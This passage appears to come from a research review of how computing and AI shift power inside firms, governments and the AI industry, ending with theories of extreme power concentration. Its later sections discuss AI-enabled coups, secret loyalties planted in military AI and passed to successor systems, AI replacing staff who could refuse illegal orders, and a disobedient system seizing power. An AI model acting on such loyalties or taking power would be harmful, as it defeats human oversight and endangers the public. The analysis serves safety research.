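The model fits much of the evidence. The customer-support assistant could only advise, and novices gained most from it. In the payroll data, employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to do tasks for them. Where people used it more as a helper, employment of young workers did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly.

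The model's prediction that basic autonomous AI should push some workers up into solving harder problems has less support, because Hosseini and Lichtinger found little senior work moving into junior jobs. Perhaps this shift takes longer, or firms prefer to give such work to people who already have experience. The model covers pay and who does which work. As in Garicano's version, nobody in it seeks power, so it cannot be used to predict whether a better-paid solver also has more say over what the firm does.

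### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which managers' authority is easier to see. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The company paid for AI tools without limiting how much anyone used them.

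The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The order had little immediate effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. The researchers attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not establish how much of it was due to AI.

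Other developers normally review a change before the company accepts it. The number of changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

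Code review lets developers object to one another's work. As people reviewed less code, some control over it probably moved from individual reviewers to whoever set the rules for the automated ones. A similar shift occurred with Dutch speeding fines. But He and colleagues did not study who set the company's rules or whether developers had objected to them. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so more human review may have prevented few serious mistakes, although gradual damage to the code might not appear in that figure.

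Managers increased their own code output the most, by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers at different levels. The comparison included only 42 managers, and many had written little code before, so the increase may amount to very few changes. Still, a manager who can fix something without asking a developer depends on developers a little less.

The study does not cover pay or job losses, so it cannot show whether developers shared in the gain. It does show that senior management could set a target and choose how to measure it, and that the company reached the target in the tenth month. Other employers have put more pressure on their staff. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who had not adopted AI tools. Unlike the social workers in Chattanooga, those engineers could not safely ignore a new system.

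### Juniors, seniors and managers

AI might also help people with little authority to speak up. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea, divided into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group made two company decisions. Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI posted arguments against the view that most of the group was starting to favor. In a third set, the AI also took private messages from the junior, reworded them and posted them as its own.

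The final decision matched the seniors' preference in 80% of cases, and neither having the AI pass on juniors' messages nor having it make only its own arguments was enough to change that. When the AI passed on their messages, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because seniors gave little weight to anything the AI posted and the juniors saw their own arguments ignored. Juniors felt better when the AI made only its own arguments. Lee and Lee warn that seniors may also rebut an AI's objections to strengthen their own position, but they report no measurements of this.

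This result fits the reinforcement hypothesis, since the people in charge stayed in charge whatever the AI did. However, the seniors outnumbered the junior three to one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of numbers. Testing groups with one senior and three juniors would help separate them.

Employees' influence also depends on whether they can decide when to use AI. Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026), in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, ran workshops with 15 designers who plan how people will use software and other products. The designers weighed the time AI saved against its effects on their skills, responsibilities and professional worth. Compliance requirements and organizational habits also shaped how they adopted it. One exercise let designers imagine that their leaders had ordered them to use AI. Their answers can show how designers think about such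 orders, but not how often leaders give them or who prevails when the two disagree.

Some experts think the balance of power could still move in either direction. In Melbourne Business School's *How will AI shape organisational power dynamics?*, the management professor Nathanael Fast suggests that young employees who are good with AI could leapfrog their superiors, or that people in power could make it harder for them to advance. Shirangi and Pittinsky expect AI to centralize decisions at first, and then some organizations to stay centralized while others hand decisions back. Both views may be right, but almost any result would fit them. They would be more useful if they predicted which organizations would go which way, perhaps based on who controls decisions about AI.

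None of these studies counted managers or measured their span of control before and after a firm adopted generative AI, so the old forecast that computers would remove most middle managers is still untested for this technology. Two of the findings suggest opposite effects on span of control. If customers' requests for a manager took up all of a supervisor's time, a fall of a quarter would let each supervisor take on a third more staff, but the effect would be smaller because such requests are only part of the job. If a firm has ten juniors for every senior and then employs 9% fewer juniors, each senior has about nine.

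### Exposure and use in government

Evidence on government is thinner. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) studied US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. Where an agency's AI exposure rose, the share of its staff in routine administrative, clerical and manual jobs tended to fall. More exposed agencies also had a growing share of experts and smaller differences in pay. These findings are easy to misread as showing that AI replaced the clerks.

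Pieroni and Rossello Roig warn against that conclusion. They gave each occupation a fixed exposure score, so an agency's average score can change only when its mix of occupations changes. For example, an agency might have 50 mechanics with a score of 0.2 and 50 lawyers with a score of 0.8, for an average of 0.5. If it replaces ten mechanics with ten lawyers, the average rises to 0.56 and the share of routine jobs falls from 50% to 40%, even if nobody there has ever used AI.

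The study therefore describes how federal staffing changed, and many things besides AI could have caused the change. During the period it covers, civil service protections and fixed pay scales also made it hard for agencies to cut staff quickly. Pieroni and Rossello Roig argue that under such rules, agencies tend to shift people between kinds of work instead of dismissing them.

*AI and Government Workers* (Shorey 2025), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, examines how state and local governments have used AI and older automated tools. Shorey drew on news reports, research, government documents and private discussions with officials, researchers and technology companies. In the cases described, the tools could make work more stressful, devalue workers' skills and make individuals responsible for more. Staff who had little control over the tools often faced new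 kinds of errors and more work. The cases are a selection, so they show that these effects can happen but not how common they are.

One case, from a book by Virginia Eubanks, is an earlier automation project in Indiana. The state stopped having caseworkers interview applicants for health cover and food aid, and used online forms and a call centre instead. Denials rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. The change hurt both applicants and experienced staff.

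Public employees have also adopted AI without waiting for an official decision. Shorey cites an October 2023 survey in which mayors reported that only 2% of cities were using AI. In a September 2024 survey of senior staff at all levels of government, more than half said they used it regularly. The surveys covered different people almost a year apart, but the difference is large enough to suggest a good deal of unofficial use. As with personal computers in city hall, this use does not necessarily give employees control over the main systems. A caseworker who uses a chatbot to summarize a policy may save time without gaining any say over the software that determines eligibility.

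### The Department of Government Efficiency

In January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal costs. Shorey recounts that DOGE repeatedly claimed the government could be automated. Federal agencies announced "AI-first" strategies after a hiring freeze and the loss of 23,000 workers through buyouts, firings and resignations.

Political leaders probably gained influence over career staff, because officials who have left can no longer delay decisions or object to them. But the freeze and the departures came before the AI strategies, which is evidence against AI as the cause, and a government can freeze hiring or dismiss people without AI. The promise of automation may still have helped by making it seem that the work would continue without the staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger offer a similar explanation for the early fall in junior hiring, that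 the expectation of AI may have mattered before AI could do the work.

Control over data may matter more. DOGE's staff also sought access to databases that career officials ran. Like the corporate accountants at Golden Triangle, political appointees who can search an agency's records directly, perhaps with an AI system to interpret them, need the agency's own experts less.

Whether this would count as reinforcement depends on who held power before. The president already had formal authority over the agencies, but job protections and expert knowledge gave career staff some practical independence. To settle this, researchers would need a record of how often career staff prevailed over political appointees before 2025. They could then compare agencies that lost similar numbers of staff but differed in how much they used AI and in who could access their data.

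## Which companies gain from AI, 2023 to 2026

AI can give a company's managers more influence over their staff even as the company loses business to a rival. Which companies gain depends partly on whether they supply AI or use it. Among suppliers, a few incumbents dominate chips and cloud computing, while newcomers have done best in developing models. Among users, large companies have adopted AI more widely, but there is only weak evidence that generative AI has increased their lead over smaller rivals.

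### Use of AI by company size

The best official figures for the United States come from a Census Bureau survey that goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the results released on 22 October 2026, averaging six surveys to reduce noise.

| Employees | Businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks |
|---|---|
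| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |

About a fifth of the smallest businesses used AI in August, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*. A chart in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share among businesses of all sizes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

Small businesses were late to start using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put overall use at 17% to 20% in the six months to early May. Your AI Reference (2026), a website that summarized the bureau's findings, adds that use had barely changed at businesses with fewer than 20 employees. The national rate has since risen by almost five points. Most American employers have fewer than 20 employees, so the rate could hardly have risen that much unless many of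 them had begun using AI.

The longer trend is harder to interpret because the survey question changed. The Census Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Much of the resulting jump in the figures came from the new wording.

Other measures are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. These sources probably cover different businesses and define use differently.

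The share of businesses that use AI also understates the share of employees who work at such businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025 to 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms had 32% of all employees. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it. However, of all the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

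The difference in adoption would not by itself shift much business to larger companies. If AI raised sales by 10% at every company that uses it, then at October's adoption rates, companies with at least 250 employees would grow by 4.1% as a group, and those with 20 to 49 employees by 2.4%. If each group began with half of a market, the larger companies would end with 50.4%. To concentrate an industry noticeably, AI would have to raise sales much more at the large companies that use it than at the small ones.

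### Whether large companies gain more from using AI

The main evidence that AI reinforces the position of already powerful companies comes from before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used résumés and job advertisements to measure how much American public companies invested in AI specialists during the 2010s. Companies that invested more grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Most of this growth went to companies that were already large, and industry concentration rose alongside it, as one would expect if AI helps create superstar firms.

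That finding may not carry over to generative AI. In the 2010s, a company usually needed its own specialists and plenty of its own data to use AI, which favoured large companies. A small company can now rent a model that someone else has trained. The study also covered only public companies, so it left out most start-ups.

Later research suggests that a company's age matters as well as its size. McElheran (2026) examines Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 on AI in industrial firms. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, as they bought robots, shed workers and accumulated unfinished goods. Early adopters that got through this dip grew faster on average. Young firms, particularly start-ups that were trying to grow, fared better than older incumbents.

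An earlier version of the research, McElheran (2025), describes forces that help and hinder large incumbents. They can spread the cost of a new system over more sales, and they often have the management and skills to use it well. But they also have more established ways of working to change. Which matters more may depend on whether a company adds AI to its existing process or has to rebuild the process around it.

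The average growth of early adopters somewhat overstates the benefit of AI, because it excludes firms that did not survive the dip. The comparison between young and old firms is more relevant here, although it also predates generative AI.

More recently, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the executives' firms used AI, and younger and more productive firms were more likely to use it. This is compatible with the Census Bureau's figures, because a firm can be both young and large.

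Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. They had little reason to hide a large effect, though they could easily have missed a small one. If they are right, there was little gain for companies of any size to capture by early 2026. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three years.

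### A trial of 515 start-ups

Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of AI from the qualities of the firms that choose it. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) avoided this problem with a randomized trial of 515 high-growth start-ups. The start-ups were taking part in a three-month online accelerator, a training programme for young companies (Nielsen, *Redesigning Workflows for AI*).

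Every start-up received access to leading AI models, credits for using them and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, where some of the researchers work. One group also received information about how other firms had reorganized production around AI. The researchers wanted this group to look for uses in more parts of the business, instead of only speeding up tasks where AI was an obvious fit.

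The start-ups that received the information found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. Buteau, summarizing the paper, concludes that AI improved firms' overall performance when their teams learned where to reorganize work, and that getting the tools was not enough.

Both groups had the same models and training, so the information must account for the difference. Not knowing what to do with AI therefore held back even start-ups that could use it for free. This is encouraging for small companies, because examples from other firms are cheap to share, unlike the expensive, hard-to-copy proprietary systems that Bessen says protect leading firms.

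The trial does not establish that small companies can catch up with large ones, because it included no large ones. A big retailer could read the same examples and might gain just as much, or more if it has the staff to try many ideas at once. High-growth start-ups in an accelerator are also unusual among small businesses. A family restaurant has fewer processes to redesign and probably nobody with the time to redesign them. A better test would be to give the same information to small companies and their large competitors, then see whose market share grew.

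### More developers at the frontier

The number of language model developers grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to a 2026 OECD policy brief on AI markets. The number of models in use rose from 22 to 453 over the same period.

The OECD also estimated that the number of developers at the "economic frontier", which consists of the best models available at each price, rose from two to eight in three years. The eight include large technology companies and specialized newcomers from the United States and China. Models from both groups usually stay at the frontier for only a few months before better or cheaper ones replace them.

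A developer can reach this frontier without competing to build the most capable model. Suppose one model scores 90 on a test and costs $10 for a given amount of use, a second scores 70 and costs $1, and a third scores 65 and costs $2. The first two are at the frontier because nobody offers a better model for the same price or less. The third is not, because the second is better and cheaper. But the second model's developer may be far from able to build the first. The presence of eight developers at the frontier is therefore good evidence of competition on value for money, but weaker evidence that eight companies can build the most capable models.

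The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few large sellers dominate it. The number of developers that have entered does not measure their market shares, and the OECD says figures on those are hard to obtain. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counted only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. There were many more open models, but most users had settled on a few.

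Customers have benefited from the competition. The OECD found that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. The price of a finished task may fall less, or rise, because AI agents use far more computing than chatbots do. If an agent uses ten times as much, the task costs twice as much as before, even after an 80% price cut.

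### How far open-weight models lag behind

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produces, and run it on their own computers. The better an open-weight model is, the more it limits the power of closed-model developers over their customers, because a company can run it without its developer's continuing permission.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka took each leading open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

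On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

The lag has varied without a clear trend. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Raschka could compare only public models, so the lag behind the models leading developers use internally may be longer.

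Other methods show open models lagging further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests may be a better guide to how it performs on a new task.

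For most companies, a lag of three to ten months is too short to give customers of the best closed models a lasting advantage. A retailer that waits half a year for a better stock-planning model loses little. The lag matters much more when being first decides the outcome, as when someone tries to find a flaw in a bank's software before the bank does.

Established companies sometimes release open-weight models too. Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies, can earn money by renting out the computers that run a model it gives away.

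### Chips and cloud computing

Incumbents are much more secure in chips and cloud computing than in AI models. According to figures the OECD cites for 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that developers mostly use to train and run AI, and three companies had 74% of the global cloud market. These figures are three years old, and a large market share does not by itself prove that a company faces no real competition. But there are strong reasons to expect the leaders to last.

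A new chip takes years and a lot of money to design, and customers have already written their software for existing chips. A cloud company has to build data centres before they earn anything, and its customers find it expensive to move. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. A newcomer can train a model using published methods, but it still has to secure its own power supply.

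The OECD also warns that companies may use a strong position in one layer to gain a strong position in another. A cloud company that develops its own models can bundle them with services its customers already buy, or give its own developers priority access to scarce chips. It could also reserve its most capable models for selected customers. In that case, falling prices for ordinary models would not be evidence that the market was open.

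### Who controls a leading developer

A company that gains from AI may be controlled by very few people. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to describe its ownership when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the five classes of share in the filing, four of which show how the company separates ownership from control.

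| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| F, a single share | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

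Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company before the sale. The Class F share gives them far more control than their ownership would. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but they would keep that control after doing so. It ends only when their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Public shareholders have influence mainly when the founders disagree. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shares. If they do agree, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing. Public shareholders own much of the company but have almost no power, in Dahl's sense, over its decisions.

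Anthropic's trust is a real check on the founders when the company is divided, but a weaker one when employees support them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors, while the general vote elects the other three. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

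AI did not create this kind of arrangement. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions that Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap also have extra votes. OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a separate body meant to protect its mission (Fortune, 2026). The filing shows who has formal authority over one important supplier, but it does not show that a few people control the industry.

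### What newcomers owe to incumbents

Anthropic, founded in 2021, is a newcomer that now competes with Google for the lead in AI models. But incumbents also gain from its success. After the share sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, so together they have a claim on more than a quarter of any profits.

Anthropic completed the sale on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares at the same time: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner notes that five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

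Anthropic, a newcomer, expected to net about $117 billion from its share sale. That would cover about 13% of the roughly $900 billion it had committed to spend over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

None of these partners has a general vote. Their contracts give them other leverage, including conditions on when Anthropic can draw on their financing and rights if it fails to pay rent. Zinner found no evidence that any of them had used these rights to pressure the company, and Anthropic's reliance on several suppliers should make that harder for any one of them.

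New companies can thus enter model development, but only if they can raise enormous sums, and much of that money goes to the chip and cloud companies whose position is hardest to challenge. Those incumbents gain whichever developer wins, as long as the winner still has to buy from them. A developer could escape this dependence by designing its own chips and building its own data centres, but it would then be an incumbent in those parts of the industry too.

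## What the record implies for theories of extreme power concentration

A few companies dominate AI chips and cloud computing, but they are far from ruling everyone else. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice group 80,000 Hours. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call concentration extreme only if a small group gains power through AI, uses it to severely disempower most people, and becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result.

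Nearly all the research on computers in organizations concerns how people gain power. Much less of it is about whether those who gain it could disempower a majority, and almost none is about whether they could do so permanently. The research is therefore more useful for testing the premises of a theory of extreme power concentration than for testing its conclusion.

### Three theories of how it could happen

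*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) sets out the coup theory. People who want to seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse. AI systems might replace them, including the soldiers. If a small group can make these systems obey it even when its orders are illegal, and nobody able to stop the group finds out in time, the group can take over the state.

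80,000 Hours describes three ways AI might enable a military coup. Developers might openly train military AI to obey a head of state. Someone might give it a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to work as intended while serving that person. Or attackers might hack into many military systems at once. A successful coup would still fall short of extreme power concentration, because even the most powerful government does not make all the world's important decisions.

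In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Hadshar explained the lost-leverage theory. It holds that power could become extremely concentrated even without a coup. Ordinary people have some hold over the powerful because they can withhold their labour. If AI can do nearly all work, they lose this hold, while a few people with large AI workforces can carry out projects that once needed thousands of willing employees. Laws and elections might survive on paper without constraining those few people.

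Hadshar imagines an America where people still vote, but parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what everyone else believes.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose influence, perhaps including the people at the top. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. Competition pushes each organization to replace people with AI, whether or not anyone wants the overall result, and a loss of influence in one part of society makes losses elsewhere more likely. People end up with little control and may be unable to recover it.

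Kulveit and colleagues quote an earlier description by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of how competition might push people out of company decisions. Companies automate their internal work to move faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are quicker. A firm that kept people in its decisions could lose business even if its decisions were just as good.

In this theory, people can lose power without anyone else gaining it. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), gradual scenarios of this kind also assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption. That assumption needs defending, since AI companies depend on paying customers, steady electricity and working courts, which the upheaval in these scenarios could damage.

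### Comparing the premises with the history of computing

| Premise | Theories that need it | Evidence from computing |
|---|---|---|
| People who control a technology shape it to their own advantage | Coup, lost leverage | Good support, but the effects were small |
| Leaders share influence because they need other people's work | All three | Good support inside workplaces |
| Competition makes organizations replace people | Gradual disempowerment | Some support |
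| A leading group can stay ahead of its rivals | Coup, lost leverage | Mixed |
| Existing checks fail to stop the people in charge | Coup, lost leverage | They failed for years, then worked |
| A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others | Gradual disempowerment | Very little, because most studies covered one area |
| AI can do nearly all human work | All three | None |
| AI obeys its controllers, even against the law | Coup | None |
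| The gains in power are permanent | All three, if the result is to be extreme | None |

There is good evidence that people shape technology to suit themselves, as the corporate accountants did at Golden Triangle and managers did at General Electric's Lynn plant. But the effects were usually small. In the 1975 survey of local governments, top managers' control over computing was only weakly related to how often computer-generated information reached them. Even a weak tendency could matter a lot over decades if each gain made the next one easier, but nobody measured whether that happened.

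AI also reinforced existing divisions of power, as in the large cities where departments already had some independence. If it had the same effect on a whole country, a democracy's courts, parliament, companies and unions would keep their ability to check one another. A dictatorship would become more secure, as the Chinese evidence on facial recognition and local unrest suggests. The reinforcement hypothesis by itself therefore predicts extreme concentration only where power is already highly concentrated.

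Technology has sometimes changed which group held the most power in a society. 80,000 Hours credits the printing press with helping to shift power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines with shifting it from landowners to capitalists. Research on offices may therefore be a poor guide to changes this large, and those who gain most from AI may not be today's rulers or largest companies.

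The resistance of the machinists and the divisional accountants fits the idea that leaders share influence because they need other people. It is less clear that political rights depend on labour in the same way. Qureshi objected that people would be outraged to lose rights they had campaigned for over decades. Hadshar agreed that a country like the United States would probably not take away the vote, but she expects voting to decide less. Retired people sell no labour, yet governments court their votes, which counts against a simple link between work and political influence. However, those governments still depend on other people's work.

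Competition did push organizations to replace people, but often only once money was short. Energy Inc. had most of the necessary programs for years but cut its middle managers only after rivals entered its market. *Gradual Disempowerment* also quotes Paul Christiano, who expects machine learning to make people better at getting whatever they can measure. In a small example of this, the software company doubled its accepted code changes while people reviewed a smaller share of them.

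The evidence on whether leaders stay ahead is mixed. Amazon and Dell displaced older firms, but turnover among leading companies fell after 2000. In AI, the number of developers offering the best value has grown, and open-weight models are only months behind. How much a few months matter depends on how fast the leader's AI is improving. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At one doubling every 3.5 months, a leader with a six-month head start can handle tasks about 3.3 times as long as its rival can. If automated research then let only the leader double its task length every month, the ratio would reach 64 after another six months. If both sped up equally, the ratio would stay at 3.3. A lasting lead therefore requires AI to speed up the leader's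 research much more than everyone else's.

The usual checks on power had some effect, but slowly. In both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair, it took more than four years for anyone to abandon the disputed rule. Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved to work at human speeds, and a delay of several years could be too long if an organization with a vast AI workforce can entrench itself in months. She also thinks how journalists and the Supreme Court get their information may matter more than what the general public believes. Robodebt supports this concern, because an official misled the Ombudsman investigating the scheme.

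No computer has ever been able to do nearly all human work, so past computing cannot test the premise that matters most to all three theories. Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about extreme concentration. Forecasts are a poor substitute for evidence. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance of automating all occupations only by 2116, even though the two questions are very similar.

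Earlier computer systems, such as payroll programs, also could not be loyal or disloyal to anyone. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that plotters who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it. A disobedient system could then easily take power for itself. If so, a coup would be just as dangerous for everyone else, but the plotters might gain nothing from it.

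Permanence is equally hard to test. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. Hadshar thinks a single world power would face no such threat, or that several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of resources, though she is unsure whether that will be technically possible.

### Replacing people who could refuse

Every organization in the older research needed a large staff. Stead and Hobbs think AI could reduce that need at the top as well as the bottom. Heads of state have had to keep the support of generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders have had to satisfy boards and senior executives. A leader whose AI systems carried out orders directly would need these people less.

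A partly automated organization can be a poor guide to a fully automated one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if everyone who handles it cooperates, and each person independently has a 3% chance of refusing.

| People who must cooperate | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 2 | 94% |

The order will probably fail even if only 50 of the 100 people remain. Most of the protection disappears as the number falls from 50 to 10. The two California cities cut only about a fifth of their middle managers over a decade, so we can learn little from them about the bottom half of the table.

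People do not decide independently whether to obey, because leaders promote loyal subordinates and one refusal can encourage others. AI systems are likely to be even less independent of one another. If one copy of a model obeys, the others probably will too, so a hundred copies do not provide a hundred separate chances of refusal.

If staff lose the power to refuse, AI could widen existing gaps in power rather than just preserve them. In the earlier two-group calculation, the stronger group pulled ahead only when its share of the new influence was larger than its existing share. Staff who could refuse sometimes prevented that, as at Kongsberg and Golden Triangle. An employer that no longer needs its staff can keep nearly all of the new influence.

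AI had not gone that far in the workplaces researchers had studied by 2026. The clearest warning is the fall in junior hiring, because people who are never hired have no work to withhold. AI's part in that fall is still uncertain.

### Acting as well as informing

Most of the systems in the older research gave managers information that they then had to act on. An AI agent can also take the action, such as sending a warning letter, cancelling an order or rewriting the staff rota, so in Dahl's terms it can supply the means of power as well as the base.

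AI agents could remove a limit on how much a powerful person gains from a computer. Suppose a city manager has time to pursue five problems a week. A report that identifies 50 problems instead of 10 helps little, because the manager can still pursue only five. With agents to follow up, the manager could pursue all 50. But department heads with their own agents could respond just as quickly, so the manager would gain an advantage over them only by having more or better agents.

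Some older systems, such as those behind Dutch speeding fines and Robodebt, acted without waiting for a person. They applied one fixed rule to everyone, while an agent can adapt its actions to each case. Robodebt also took far more from the people it affected than most of the office systems did, which is a reason to take seriously the difference between systems that inform people and systems that act on their own.

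Agents could also make it easier to turn money into power. Hadshar told Qureshi that even a billionaire struggles to hire the right people, that organizations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and that a country cannot quickly produce more workers. None of these limits applies to AI, because an owner can run more copies by paying for more computing power.

Suppose large workforces are so hard to coordinate that a company's output grows only with the square root of its budget. A company with 100 times its rival's budget then produces 10 times as much. If AI removed the coordination problem completely, the richer company would produce 100 times as much. It could then invest its extra earnings in more AI, so its lead would grow each year. Hadshar accepts that a shortage of computing power could slow this. AI may not make coordination so easy either, since the software company's developers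 soon produced more code than their colleagues could review.

### Power that no organization chart shows

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that AI agents give organizations a new and mostly unexamined source of power. Someone has to decide what an agent tries to achieve, what it may do, and which records it consults to check whether it has permission. These decisions are often spread among engineers, purchasing staff and vendors, and they seldom appear in the documents that set out who may decide what.

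For example, a company might let an agent approve orders of up to $10,000 and leave larger ones to the head of purchasing. Of 1,000 orders a month, 300 are above the limit. An engineer raises the limit to $50,000, which only 40 orders exceed. The head of purchasing keeps the same title and formal authority but now makes 40 decisions a month instead of 300.

Shariff borrows a distinction from the sociologist Max Weber between the right to give an order and the probability that people will obey it. Employees have ambitions of their own and often fail to comply, so someone can have the right to give an order and still be unlikely to be obeyed. An agent has no such ambitions, and Shariff argues that this makes it "a perfect instrument" for whoever configures it, rather than neutral. "Perfect" is too strong, because agents misunderstand instructions and developers cannot yet guarantee that they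 will behave as intended, but an imperfect agent can still be easier to direct than a department full of people.

Shariff, an independent researcher, has not yet tested the framework, though the influence of the designers at Golden Triangle and in the Dutch grants department makes the argument plausible. But the old forecast that technicians would rule mostly failed, and established managers usually kept control of what the technicians built. If managers also keep control of how agents work, configuration will mostly reinforce their existing power.

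They may have more trouble noticing when they have lost it, though. Golden Triangle's database took more than two years to build, but an engineer can change an agent's permissions in minutes.

Configuration could also widen a gap over time, because whoever sets an agent's permissions may also decide who can change them later. 80,000 Hours warns of a more extreme version, in which AI systems with secret loyalties pass those loyalties on to the next systems they help build. The winner of one dispute would then enter the next with an advantage that opponents might not know about, whereas the divisional accountants knew who had taken their data.

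### The case for slower change

These differences matter only if organizations hand a lot of work to agents. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how quickly AI transforms society. Two of them made an earlier case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

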